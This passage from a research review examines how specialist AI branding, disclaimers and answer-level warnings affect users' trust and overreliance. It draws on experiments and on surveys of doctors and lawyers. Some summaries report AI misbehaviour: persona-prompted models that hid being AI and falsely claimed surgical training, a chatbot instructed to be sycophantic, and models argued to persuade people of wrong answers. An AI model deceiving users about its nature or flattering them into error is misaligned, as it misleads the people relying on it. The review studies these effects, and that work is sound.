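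Participants updated in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have under the model (a ratio of 0.52). This ratio comes from the 3,430 updates left after the strictest rule excluded people whose hypothetical answers made no sense. Looser rules kept up to 6,560 updates and gave ratios of 0.47 to 0.49. Noise in the firmness estimates could explain some of the shortfall, because it would pull the ratio towards zero. But if people really do update half as far, the first user in the table would still be above 80% after ten answers with full feedback.

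Beliefs also carried over between tasks. When a participant finished one task with a belief 10 points higher, they started the next with a belief 3 to 4 points higher, depending on the statistical model. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over between unrelated tasks as irrational. That seems too strict, because a system that fails at grammar may well be poor generally, and a sensible user could take this into account. Part of the correlation may also come from people who are optimistic about every system. Participants who were one point higher on a five-point scale of trust in automation started each task about 8 points higher. Still, the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task, which depended on the random order, also predicted the next starting belief when the analysis left out participants' own estimates. That is better evidence that experience in one field affects expectations in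 another.

The Bayesian benchmark applies only to beliefs, but delegation followed beliefs. By the published coefficients, a belief 10 points higher went with 17 to 20% higher odds of letting the AI answer. Among people with the same belief, those more confident in their own ability delegated less. Reliance is therefore likely to lag behind the AI's actual record, as beliefs do. Participants saw the correct answer after every question, whereas someone who asks an AI lawyer about a lease may not learn for years, if ever, whether the answer was right.

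Biswas and colleagues suggest in their discussion that presenting a model as an "expert" might lower users' confidence in themselves and so lead them to overrely on it, but they didn't test this. If this is true, a specialist label could increase reliance without changing what people think of the product, and the effect would not appear in product ratings.

### One model under several names

Biswas and colleagues gave their assistant one identity throughout. No experiment has tested what happens when a company sells the same model as an "AI lawyer", an "AI nurse" and an "AI tutor", so what follows is inference from the carry-over result.

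Users who take the three products for separate systems may carry over less of what they have learned. Suppose someone's estimate of the AI lawyer drops by 40 points after it invents several legal cases. At the measured rate, they would start about 12 points lower when asking the same assistant a medical question. If the assistant had a new name, they might instead start from whatever they expect of an "AI nurse", without realizing that the invented cases were evidence about the model both products share.

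But separate names could also help. An assistant's accuracy differs between fields, and a user who expects it to be as good at grammar as at picture questions will trust it where it is usually wrong. Biswas and colleagues recommend separating tasks more clearly for this reason. Specialist names do this, but they improve calibration only if the expectations they set are more accurate than those users would have carried over from other tasks.

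Names may not completely stop the carry-over either. Biswas and colleagues cite an experiment by Richardson and colleagues in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use other, unrelated algorithms. If that applies here, a bad AI lawyer could make people warier of an AI nurse, even one made by a different company and running on a different model.

### Whether users notice wrong answers

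All of this assumes that users can recognise a failure, which lay readers of medical answers often can't. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants compared doctors' answers with AI answers of high and low accuracy, and couldn't reliably tell which came from doctors. On average, they rated even the low-accuracy AI answers slightly above the doctors' for qualities such as validity and trustworthiness, though the difference was not significant. Participants rated single answers, so the study doesn't show what they would have done with them. But readers like these would be close to the bottom row of the table, where using the product doesn't correct the expectation.

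People who know the field learn differently from people who don't. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) showed 40 pictures of insects and other arthropods to 111 people, about half of whom had studied entomology. A simulated classifier named each animal and was right 47.5% of the time. Some participants saw all the correct answers first, and others saw all the errors first. Everyone rated their trust after every five pictures.

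Whether correct answers or errors came first made no significant difference to novices, who trusted the system throughout and overestimated its accuracy. Among the experienced participants who saw correct answers first, 21 of 28 said their trust had started high and then fallen, as it should have. Among those who saw errors first, only 8 of 27 said their trust rose as the system improved, and 11 said they had distrusted it throughout. One noticed that the system got much better towards the end but had already dismissed it.

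So first impressions mattered for people who could judge the answers, because novices couldn't form a bad impression from mistakes they didn't notice. The study's design may have exaggerated this. The researchers told participants to consult the highlighted parts of the picture when they didn't recognise an animal, and an expert had drawn those highlights, so novices saw good explanations even when the animal's name was wrong.

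This suggests that a specialist product's name matters least to professionals once they have seen a few answers in their own field, and that early mistakes could reduce their trust in it for a long time. Patients or tenants may keep the expectations they formed from the name, in which case the extra reliance would last longest among the people least able to judge whether it was warranted.

### Assistants that are always wrong

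In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer 30 tricky questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discuss five of them with an adviser. In most conditions the adviser was a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. During the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched answers.

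| Experiment | Correct answer shown after each conversation? | Switched after four right answers | Switched after four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students, unsure of their last answer) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students, unsure of their last answer) | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 (conversation groups, sure of their last answer) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 (conversation groups, sure of their last answer) | No | 38% | 48% |

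Without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times. The bad assistant's apparent advantage in the last row is not significant. In Experiment 3, the researchers randomly assigned people to receive feedback or no feedback. In the last conversation, the assistant always argued against the participant's correct answer. Nearly half of those who had talked to the always-wrong assistant without feedback gave up that answer.

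Participants had some ability to tell true corrections from false ones. Pooling the experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that someone who was 90% sure of their own answer was about 17 percentage points more likely to accept a true correction than a false one. At 50% sure, the difference was about one point. People mostly ask an AI about things they are unsure of, so this protection is weakest where they need it. Students who had resisted the assistant's false claims in earlier conversations were more sceptical of it in the last one only if someone had told them they were right to resist.

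Ratings again did not match behaviour. In Experiment 1, students who had seen the correct answers rated the always-wrong assistant's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but 61% of them still switched to its answer.

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. Participants knew only that they were talking to "an advisor", though 94% of those who talked to GPT-5 later guessed that it was an AI. In the first conversation, before the adviser had a track record, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, compared with 50% for human advisers. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and "is lost rather than gained".

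GPT-5 had no specialist label in that experiment. If people already switch to an unlabelled chatbot's answer four times out of five, a label can't raise reliance much further, which may be another reason why the recent label experiments found so little effect. A label might still slow the loss of trust after errors, but only an experiment with repeated use would show that.

The setting probably inflated the switching rates. Participants earned nothing for being right, most people find the questions confusing, and the model was set up to make the strongest case it could for each wrong answer. A real product's mistakes are accidental and perhaps less persuasive. But no real product is wrong every time, so users would find it harder to recognise a pattern in its errors.

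### When web search is one click away

Users of real products can look things up, and chatbots that search the web usually give links. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tested how much this helps. They gave 199 people six difficult factual questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, and three of the six answers were right. Participants could question the chatbot further, click a "Web Search" button or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

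Participants still relied heavily on the chatbot. Based on the published coefficients, the odds of a correct final answer were nearly eight times higher when the chatbot was correct. Underreliance also persisted, because participants who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot tended to reject its answer even when it was correct.

Whether participants checked the chatbot's answers depended mostly on habit. Of the participants, 82 opened pages other than AI tools on all six questions, and 63 never did. The chatbot's accuracy had no detectable effect on whether people checked. Participants who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere, but Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the task, so people may partly have been describing what they had just done.

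Opening ordinary web pages didn't predict more accurate answers, but opening other AI tools did. This may be because the researchers chose questions on which search results conflict and took the chatbot's wrong answers from the most common misleading results, so a quick search could easily seem to confirm an error. A search should help more with simpler facts, such as whether a cited court case exists. Every group could search the web, so the experiment can't show how much overreliance searching prevented. In an earlier medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, which Yazan and colleagues review, web search reduced blind agreement with an AI, but people with both still did worse than those without AI.

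Half the participants used a chatbot with a warm manner, which added emojis and friendly phrases to the same content. When the chatbot was wrong, the warm manner roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with it, but it had no significant effect on whether they opened other sources. So a persona can increase overreliance without a detectable change in how often people check other sources, and a product's click records wouldn't reveal the increase. It is unknown whether a professional persona has the same effect.

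If a specialist name raises trust, these results suggest that it would move some people towards never checking. It would probably have little effect on those who check everything out of habit.

### Effects on first use and effects that last

In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), Khadpe and colleagues had 260 people work with a conversational agent secretly operated by a human, and varied only the metaphor used to introduce it. People rated the agent higher when the metaphor suggested low competence than when it suggested high competence, although it performed equally well. This is probably because they judged it against what they had been led to expect. In a further study, people were more inclined to try an agent that sounded highly competent. An impressive name might therefore attract users but make them harder to please.

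Pataranutaporn and colleagues found a more durable effect in 2023. They told each participant that a mental health chatbot had caring, manipulative or no motives, then let them talk to it. Those who expected it to care rated it as more trustworthy, empathetic and effective after the conversation. In Khadpe's study, by contrast, expectations had worked against the product once people used it.

One difference is that participants in Khadpe's experiment had a task to complete and could see how well the agent helped. Whether a chatbot cares is much more open to interpretation, and someone who expects warmth can read it into an ordinary reply.

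Later work fits this reading. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), participants used a computer mouse that researchers had described as having AI support. The description raised the performance they expected, but it didn't improve their performance or how they rated the mouse after using it. People know how a mouse should feel, so they could probably judge it by using it, whatever they had been told. *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026), which reviews this kind of placebo effect in technology, notes that it tends to appear where quality is subjective or difficult to verify. Much legal and medical advice is difficult for a layperson to verify, so expectations raised by a specialist name should last longer there than the expectations about the mouse did.

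However, these studies tracked "lasting" effects only to the end of a single session. Biswas and colleagues followed people through thirty decisions, and Jones and colleagues followed them through five short conversations. Someone who uses an "AI doctor" for a year will occasionally get decisive feedback, for example when a real doctor contradicts it, but may also stop paying attention to whether it is right. We can't tell from the laboratory experiments which of these matters more.

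## Experiments on disclaimers and warnings

Companies often pair a specialist name with a notice that the product can be wrong or doesn't replace a professional. These notices might offset some of the extra reliance the name creates, even among users who never find out which answers were wrong.

There are three kinds of notice. A general warning, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes", covers everything the model writes. A role limit, such as "I am not a doctor", states that the model is not a professional. An answer-specific warning marks one claim as doubtful, for instance by colouring it orange.

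For a disclaimer or warning to change a decision, the user must notice it, understand what it means for the question at hand, believe it, and act on it by checking or rejecting the answer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of how people deal with AI errors. Nearly all measured reliance, but few measured whether people had become sceptical or tried to check. So when a warning fails, we usually can't tell which of these steps it failed at.

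### Why less reliance isn't always better

A warning can reduce overreliance and still leave people worse off. The hypothetical specialist product from the first section is right 80 times in 100. Its user accepts 95% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, and otherwise uses a fallback that is right 60% of the time. If a warning lowers both acceptance rates by 20 percentage points, the user rejects 16 more right answers and 4 more wrong ones per 100. The fallback is right in 12 of those 20 cases, compared with 16 for the product, so the user makes 4 fewer correct decisions.

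In general, if a warning lowers both rates by the same amount d, the formula from the first section reduces to

change in correct decisions per answer = −d × (p − f)

where p is the product's accuracy and f the fallback's. Such a warning helps only if the fallback is more accurate than the product, and in that case the user would do better still to ignore the product.

In the example, the warning makes the user no better at picking out wrong answers. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers stays at 15 points. But overall acceptance falls from 92% to 72%, slightly closer to the product's accuracy of 80%, so the warning might look as if it improves calibration, which is the match between people's trust and a system's accuracy. An experiment therefore has to report acceptance of right and wrong answers separately, and most experiments on disclaimers don't.

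### General warnings

In a preregistered German experiment, 508 adults read a chat in which an AI chatbot answered questions about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Some also saw a notice that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality. The notice had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found the information. Fifty-five percent of participants failed a check on whether they remembered the notice correctly, but excluding them barely changed the result, so inattention can't be the whole explanation. Participants' ratings were linked far more strongly to their existing attitude to chatbots than to the notice. The information in the chat was accurate, though, so it isn't clear that a good warning should have lowered its credibility.

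Noticing a label doesn't necessarily make people cautious either. Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *See, trust, and interact*, tracked the eye movements of 60 high school students in Henan, China, as they looked at social media posts. A simple label identifying a commenter as an AI bot drew more attention to the bot and raised trust in it. On news posts with AI-generated images, simple labels lowered trust and willingness to share. The labels disclosed AI involvement but didn't mention errors, and only about 20 students saw each version, so this is weak evidence about warnings.

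Two experiments tested general warnings in settings closer to professional advice. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study by Kıyak and colleagues in which medical students used ChatGPT for diagnostic reasoning. The standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how far the students followed its advice. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (Diep, 2025) cites an experiment by Metzger and colleagues in which an authoritative conversational style increased trust, and warning people beforehand about possible inaccuracies did not reduce it. That result is discouraging for specialist products, many of which combine an authoritative manner with a general warning.

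*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) reports the most informative behavioural test. Its 400 participants answered two difficult reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered each question before and after reading advice from GPT-4o, with a small bonus for accuracy. The advice on the LSAT questions was wrong about half the time.

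One group saw plain advice. Another saw the same advice followed by a reminder to verify it because the model might lack the full context. A third saw advice with the model's low-confidence words highlighted in red or pink. The last group had to work out the answer from advice that only implied it. The table shows how often people accepted advice that differed from their first answer. For the jars, "accepted" means they moved more than halfway towards the advice, and "helpful" advice was closer to the truth than their own estimate.

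| Version of the advice | LSAT, right advice accepted | LSAT, wrong advice accepted | Jars, helpful advice accepted | Jars, unhelpful advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 80% | 61% |
| General disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 74% | 53% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 80% | 58% |
| Answer implied | 58% | 37% | 45% | 45% |

On the LSAT questions, the disclaimer reduced how often people accepted wrong advice without reducing how often they accepted right advice, and the ratio of the two rates improved significantly (p = 0.04). In this group, people who accepted wrong advice also gained less confidence than those who accepted right advice, which didn't happen with any other version. On the jars, the disclaimer lowered acceptance of helpful and unhelpful advice by similar amounts, but neither change was significant.

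The LSAT result is encouraging, but it could be due to chance. Bo and colleagues compared this ratio with the plain version twelve times, across three interventions, two tasks and several definitions of accepting advice, and only this comparison was significant. The result is also based on just two questions. Each participant saw the disclaimer at most four times, whereas a regular chatbot user sees one every day, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore it. Participants also had to answer first, so they had already thought about the problem when the reminder appeared, while someone who starts by asking an "AI lawyer" may have no answer of their own to go back to.

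Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested whether a more explicit warning is harder to ignore. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat the participant's actions as justified. This is an example of sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with users even when the users are wrong. Three groups saw a banner above the chat throughout, and a fourth saw none. The first banner stated only that the chatbot was AI, the second added that it might agree with people who were wrong, and the third also added that this could harm their relationships and well-being.

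The plain AI banner had no detectable effect on any outcome measured. The two explicit banners lowered trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but didn't significantly change how much people thought they had been in the right, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

The explicit banners lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations, which was significant, and people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 or 0.09, which was not. The intervals for that belief include reductions of up to about 0.2. The experiment is good evidence that even blunt banners have small effects at best, but weaker evidence for the sharp contrast the paper's title suggests, in which banners change what people think of an AI without changing its influence. It also concerns flattery about personal disputes, which may be harder to resist than a wrong dose or a false legal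 citation.

### Role limits

Role limits have a problem at the second step, understanding. Most people presumably know that a chatbot has no medical licence, so "I am not a doctor" gives them little new information, and none about how often the model is right. A user could believe the notice completely and still reasonably think the answer is as good as a doctor's.

On a specialist product, a notice limiting the product's role also contradicts its name. Dietary supplements are probably the closest case in consumer research. In the United States, a maker can claim that a supplement supports healthy joints, for example, as long as the label also includes a notice that the Food and Drug Administration hasn't evaluated the claim and that the product isn't intended to treat any disease. Kesselheim, Connolly and colleagues reviewed research on these notices in 2015 and stated their conclusion in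 the title, *Mandatory Disclaimers on Dietary Supplements Do Not Reliably Communicate the Intended Issues*. With both supplements and specialist chatbots, a small notice has to overcome the reason the customer chose the product. The comparison isn't exact, since a supplement label makes one fixed claim, while a chatbot produces a new answer each time and can repeat or vary its notice.

Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, tested notices such as "This is general information, not medical advice" in a small exploratory study. Fifty-two people rated short paragraphs on finance, medicine and AI, which had no notice, a notice in small or bold type at the end, or a banner at the top. Average trust was 3.94 out of 5, and the position of the notice made no significant difference to how much people said it had influenced them. But people apparently can't report this influence reliably, since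 those who had seen no notice still rated it at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.40 for those who saw the notice in bold.

In answers to Todkar's open questions, some participants took the notices on AI paragraphs, which warned of possible inaccuracy, as a sign of honesty. One respondent had more confidence in the information because the AI seemed aware of its limits. If that reaction is common, a notice could raise trust because people believe it, but a few comments aren't enough to tell how common it is.

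Role limits can't work if models don't state them, and many models now rarely do. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions to about 17 language models from different years, three times each. They counted only explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice, not recommendations to see a doctor.

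| Year of the models | Answers with a medical disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The yearly averages depend on which models the researchers chose. The 2022 figure comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo alone, and in 2024 Gemini 1.5 Flash gave a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 2.5%. But the rate also fell across OpenAI's models, from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% for GPT-4 and none for GPT-4.5. Sharma and colleagues used the models through programming interfaces, so they did not count any notices that companies display below the chat window.

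They also found that models that were better at interpreting medical images gave fewer disclaimers (r = −0.64). They see this as a danger, because even an accurate model can't replace a professional. Some of the decline may be defensible, though, because the same blanket warning will more often lead people to reject a right answer when a model makes fewer mistakes. More worryingly, disclaimers were rare where errors could be especially dangerous. Across all years, disclaimers appeared in 14.1% of answers on symptoms and treatment but only 4.8% on emergencies and 2.5% on medication safety.

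*Curbside Chatbots* (2026), a newer count covering mental health, used an AI judge to classify 35,055 answers from 41 models. The judge found that 11% of the answers said the model was not qualified and 85% recommended consulting a professional. The two counts used different questions and models, so the 11% doesn't necessarily mean that disclaimers have recovered since 2025. In the earlier count, mental health questions drew disclaimers in 12.6% of answers across all years, more than every other category except symptoms and treatment. Rates in the newer count varied widely by model. Qwen 3.5 Plus gave the disclaimer in 91% of its answers, while 21 of the 41 models did so in fewer than 2%.

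Models also adjusted their notices to the person asking. When researchers wrote cases from the point of view of a patient or caregiver, 95% of answers recommended a professional and 14% included the disclaimer, compared with 66% and 6% when they wrote the same cases from a clinician's point of view. This is partly sensible, since clinicians have less need for advice to see a professional. But it means that a specialist product for clinicians may give fewer warnings than a general chatbot even if its maker never asked for fewer.

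I expect a recommendation such as "Consult a professional" to be more useful than a statement such as "I am not qualified", because it gives users something to do instead of leaving them to work out what follows. But these counts cover only what models write, not how anyone responded.

A specialist persona can also make a model less likely to disclose that it is an AI. Diep instructed 16 open-weight models to act as a neurosurgeon, a financial adviser, a small business owner or a classical musician, then asked how they had acquired their knowledge and what its limits were. The models acknowledged in some way that they were AIs in 99.8% of answers without a persona, but in only 36.2% across the professional personas and 24.0% as the neurosurgeon. Some models falsely claimed to have gone to medical school and trained in surgery.

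In a separate experiment with the neurosurgeon persona, adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised the disclosure rate from 22.7% to 66.6%, while a general instruction to prioritise honesty raised it only to 26.2%. So a company can keep a persona and still get more disclosure, but it has to instruct the model directly and check that the instruction works.

Diep's neurosurgeon prompt described a renowned surgeon with 25 years of experience. A product called an "AI nurse" is openly labeled as AI and may have no such biography in its system prompt, so the drop could be much smaller for it. Diep also never asked directly whether the speaker was an AI.

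### Warnings about a particular answer

Unlike the other notices, an answer-specific warning can show people which claims to check. In terms of the formula, it could lower acceptance of wrong answers much more than acceptance of right ones, but only if it appears mainly on wrong answers.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran the largest experiment on such cues. In spring 2024, 4,927 US adults read Google's AI-generated answers to nine questions, on topics such as vaccines and gun control, and rated their trust in each answer on a seven-point scale. Some participants saw answers with green highlighting on statements that had valid references and orange highlighting on claims for which the researchers had found conflicting evidence online. For each question, they saw either both colours or only orange.

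Highlighting lowered trust by an average of 0.16 points. Li and Aral conclude that highlighting lowers trust "whether that confidence is high or low", but their design doesn't quite support this, because nobody saw green highlighting alone. Trust was 0.34 points lower with orange alone than with both colours. If people saw the two versions about equally often, the published figures imply that orange alone lowered trust by about 0.33 points and that the two colours together had almost no effect. The simplest reading is that orange marks, which signal doubt, reduce trust, and green marks, which signal support, offset that reduction.

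Lower trust may have been appropriate here, since the orange claims were disputed. But participants rated whole answers, so we can't tell whether they doubted only the orange claims or the rest of the answer too. The highlighting didn't seem to make people look more closely. They spent about 5 seconds less on each question than people who saw the same answers without it.

Adding reference links had the opposite effect, raising trust by 0.09 points. Whether all the links were valid or one was broken or irrelevant made no significant difference. People who saw links spent about 6 seconds longer on each question, but Li and Aral found no evidence that they noticed the bad ones. The effect on trust is small, and a bad link didn't make the answer itself wrong. It still matters for specialist products that use retrieval, because citations can reassure users who never open them.

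Citations can also help people catch errors. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which sources were associated with less reliance on incorrect answers, while explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. This doesn't contradict Li and Aral's findings, because they measured trust and didn't vary whether the answers were correct. A link may make an answer look more credible to everyone while still helping the few people who follow it avoid a mistake.

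The highlighting in Bo's experiment shows how a warning about specific answers can become a general one. It marked words the model had given a low probability, which isn't a reliable sign of error because a model can be unsure of its wording even when its facts are right, and sure of it when they are wrong. On the LSAT questions, highlighting lowered acceptance of wrong advice by 18 percentage points and acceptance of right advice by 14, though the second change wasn't statistically significant. Participants' own first answers were right 36% of the time. With these figures in the formula, highlighting would reduce the number of correct answers for any model that is right more than about 42% of the time. Highlighting also made people rate the advice as less accurate and less helpful. On the jars, it barely changed either acceptance rate at the halfway threshold.

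A warning about the kinds of questions a system gets wrong may be more practical. Blanchard and colleagues cite work by Cabrera and colleagues in which reading descriptions of where an AI tended to fail helped people detect errors and rely on the AI more appropriately in three fields. For example, the maker of an AI lawyer could warn that the product is unreliable on recent changes to tenancy law. A tenant could act on that warning, while someone with a question about an old contract could reasonably ignore it. The maker would first have to test the product well enough to find its weak spots, and then be willing to disclose them next to a name that suggests expertise.

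### Specialist labels combined with disclaimers

None of these experiments varies both a specialist label and a disclaimer. Such an experiment would show users the same answers under a general-purpose name and a specialist name, each with and without the disclaimer. Blanchard and colleagues call the effect of a branded interface on users' judgement "understudied".

Todkar came closest to testing specialist branding, using persuasive phrases such as "experts recommend" in half of the paragraphs. These phrases didn't raise trust (3.90 with them, 3.97 without) or change how much people said the notice had influenced them. But the phrases were praise for the advice and didn't describe its source as a specialist, and the sample was far too small to detect a modest combined effect of the phrases and the notice.

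People who see "AI doctor" above "not medical advice" may dismiss the notice as a formality, or the contradiction may catch their attention and make the notice more effective than it would be under a plain name. The notice might even strengthen the label's effect if participants take it as a sign of honesty, as some of Todkar's did.

An experiment could test whether a disclaimer reduces acceptance of wrong answers less under a specialist name than under a general one. To detect a difference of 5 percentage points, researchers would need about 3,100 decisions on wrong answers in each of four groups (each name with and without the disclaimer), or roughly 12,500 in total.

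## Reliance on specialist products in ordinary use

In the experiments so far, researchers decided which name, persona or warning people saw. At work, people choose their own tools. Surveys and court records can show which products doctors and lawyers use and how some of them got into trouble, but not whether a specialist name made anyone rely on a product more, because people who already trust a product are more likely to choose it.

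### What doctors and lawyers use

The best-known specialist product for US doctors is OpenEvidence, a chatbot that answers medical questions with citations and is free for verified professionals. In *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists*, Bagla, Hanna and colleagues (2026) surveyed the doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat inpatients at a large Atlanta hospital that had not endorsed any AI tool. Offcall, a career information service, ran a larger survey of 1,000 doctors in 2025, according to a New York Times article quoted by Currier (2026). EMARKETER's *ChatGPT tops physicians' AI tools, raising pharma visibility stakes* reports a third survey, of doctors in seven countries.

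The most useful data on lawyers are company figures from a 2026 survey by Law360, a legal news service that LexisNexis owns. LexisNexis published some of the results in an article promoting its own legal product, Lexis+ with Protégé.

| Survey | People asked | Specialist product | General-purpose product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bagla and colleagues, August to September 2025 | 54 hospital clinicians | OpenEvidence 52%, ClinicalKey AI 4% | ChatGPT 7%, Copilot 2%, Gemini 2% |
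| Offcall, 2025 | 1,000 doctors | OpenEvidence 45% | ChatGPT, a little over 15% |
| EMARKETER, March 2026 | 1,165 doctors in seven countries | No comparable figure | ChatGPT 83% |
| Law360, 2026 (from LexisNexis) | Lawyers who use AI | Lexis+ with Protégé 25% | ChatGPT 54% |

The surveys of doctors disagree about ChatGPT partly because their respondents and questions differed. Bagla and colleagues let each person name only one platform, so someone who used OpenEvidence every day and ChatGPT every week counted only as an OpenEvidence user. EMARKETER's 83% figure may include more than one version of ChatGPT, and six of the seven countries surveyed are outside the United States, the only country where OpenEvidence markets itself.

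OpenEvidence's own figures are higher than Offcall's, but also more recent. The company told the Times that more than half of US doctors use it regularly and that they asked it 30 million questions in May 2026, nearly twice as many as six months earlier. However, *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, July 2026) gives the company's estimate as 40% of doctors. The two figures may be based on different definitions of a user.

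Broader surveys show how common AI is in medicine but provide little information about specialist products. *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, from the American Medical Association (AMA), reports that 81% of doctors used AI in their practices in 2026, a figure that includes the use of tools that write notes and letters. The AMA's full report shows that nearly 40% use AI to summarise research and standards of care, the task closest to what OpenEvidence does. *Clinical AI tool adoption is rapidly growing* reports that 52% of doctors use generative AI every day, based on a survey by Wolters Kluwer, which publishes the rival reference product UpToDate.

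Among lawyers, ChatGPT has about twice as many users as LexisNexis's product. Price probably explains part of the difference from US doctors, since OpenEvidence is free for them and legal research products usually require a subscription. LexisNexis interprets its product's 25% share as a sign that lawyers choose tools for accuracy and traceability. It also says that many firms keep general AI for administrative tasks and use legal AI for research. The survey results it quotes don't establish this, because the figure for firm lawyers who use AI for legal research (57%) doesn't separate the two kinds of tool.

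In a press release, OpenEvidence also treats doctors' choice of its product as an indicator of "physician trust". The company cites a randomised study of 101 doctors in which one group could use any tool. That group used OpenEvidence in 22.3% of their responses and all other outside AI tools in 19.8%. However, at least 57.9% of the responses involved no outside AI. Doctors may also have picked OpenEvidence because it was familiar or quick, and the percentages don't show whether they checked its answers.

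None of these surveys gives separate figures for how much people trust or check each kind of tool. Bagla and colleagues asked which tool people used, for what and how often. In the Law360 survey, 91% of firm lawyers were concerned about incorrect answers from AI in general, so the figure doesn't show whether they were less worried about Lexis than about ChatGPT.

One company's data suggest that the products' answers are often alike. In Doximity's *Physician Ratings of Clinical AI Tools* (2026), doctors put their own clinical questions to Doximity's chatbot, DoxGPT, and to another tool such as OpenEvidence or ChatGPT. In 67% of 1,315 comparisons, they rated the two answers "nearly the same" or one only a "bit better". Doximity had expected this because the tools rely on comparable underlying models. The doctors entered the questions on each platform themselves, so they knew which product gave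 each answer, and the names could have influenced their ratings.

### How doctors divide the work

Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a medical research and education centre, told Spichak that he uses the specialist product OpenEvidence for "a simple evidence lookup, like a drug dose", but takes tricky cases to a general-purpose model when he wants a second opinion. Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician at Georgetown University Hospital, told Spichak that he gets better answers from OpenEvidence than from the leading general models, but thinks it would be "crazy" to follow all its recommendations for every patient.

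Rodman uses the specialist product for the questions that are easiest to check and the general one for those that need the most judgement. He regards OpenEvidence and UpToDate as reference materials. For a user like him, a specialist name may indicate what a product is for without implying that it reasons better. Similarly, participants in Baccelloni and colleagues' study thought a specialised agent had a narrower range of knowledge.

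Many doctors don't seem to divide the work this way. In the Atlanta survey, 31 of the 36 AI users asked for lists of possible diagnoses, and 30 used a medical product. At least 25 therefore did both, which suggests that many of them used medical products for more than looking up doses. Most of the AI users said they used AI in under a quarter of clinical encounters.

Selanikio says he prefers OpenEvidence because its layout suits clinicians and it gives references. These are real features that a general chatbot with the same name wouldn't necessarily have. They may fully justify his preference, or the name may also contribute, and neither he nor a survey could easily separate the effect of the features from that of the name.

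### What vendors tell users

Companies that sell legal products tell lawyers that "legal AI" differs in kind from "AI". LexisNexis writes that the two "are not interchangeable". Smyth (2026), the general counsel of its legal business, makes the case at more length in a Fortune article, *Would you hire the lawyer who just got sanctioned for using AI?* Smyth starts with lawyers who cited cases that don't exist, then contrasts models "like ChatGPT and Claude" with tools connected to established legal databases. Smyth calls the gap "architectural" and doesn't expect better training to close it.

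The difference Smyth describes is mainly retrieval, which a company can add to a general-purpose model. Smyth mentions that Anthropic has released a legal plug-in for Claude, so the distinction between specialist and general-purpose products is already less clear than the advertising suggests.

The vendors don't tell lawyers to stop checking. Smyth wants lawyers to ask whether they can "trace, verify, and stand behind the output". Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, advertises that answers from its AI product CoCounsel are "grounded ONLY in our trusted content", and presents the citations as a way to double-check those answers. A busy lawyer could conclude that checking is easy or that it is hardly necessary. Even an answer that draws on a genuine case can misquote it.

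Thomson Reuters' *Why source quality determines AI reliability in legal work* begins with three lawyers whom a court fined for citing fictitious cases, then recommends CoCounsel and its "oversight team" of more than 1,200 attorney-editors. The phrase leaves it unclear whether the editors review the database or the AI's answers, so some readers may assume that someone has already checked the answers for them.

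Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, has tracked what legal technology companies claim about hallucinations. He thinks most of the main vendors overclaimed and later backtracked, at least implicitly, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research*, which also reports that a test of 2024 versions found hallucinations in both Lexis and Westlaw products.

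Sermo, an online network for doctors, contrasts OpenEvidence with ChatGPT and Gemini, describing it as "trained exclusively on trusted medical literature". Bagla and colleagues instead describe it as a language model that retrieves information from a medical database. If they are right, its answers can still contain errors from the model's general training, and a doctor who believes Sermo's description has less reason to look for them.

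It is unknown how much claims of specialisation change users' behaviour. Members of the public found an AI's argument hardly more persuasive when Teigen and colleagues told them the AI had been trained on medical data. But professionals see these claims repeatedly, often from companies whose databases they have used for years, and no experiment has tested how they respond under those conditions.

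### Lawyers who filed false citations

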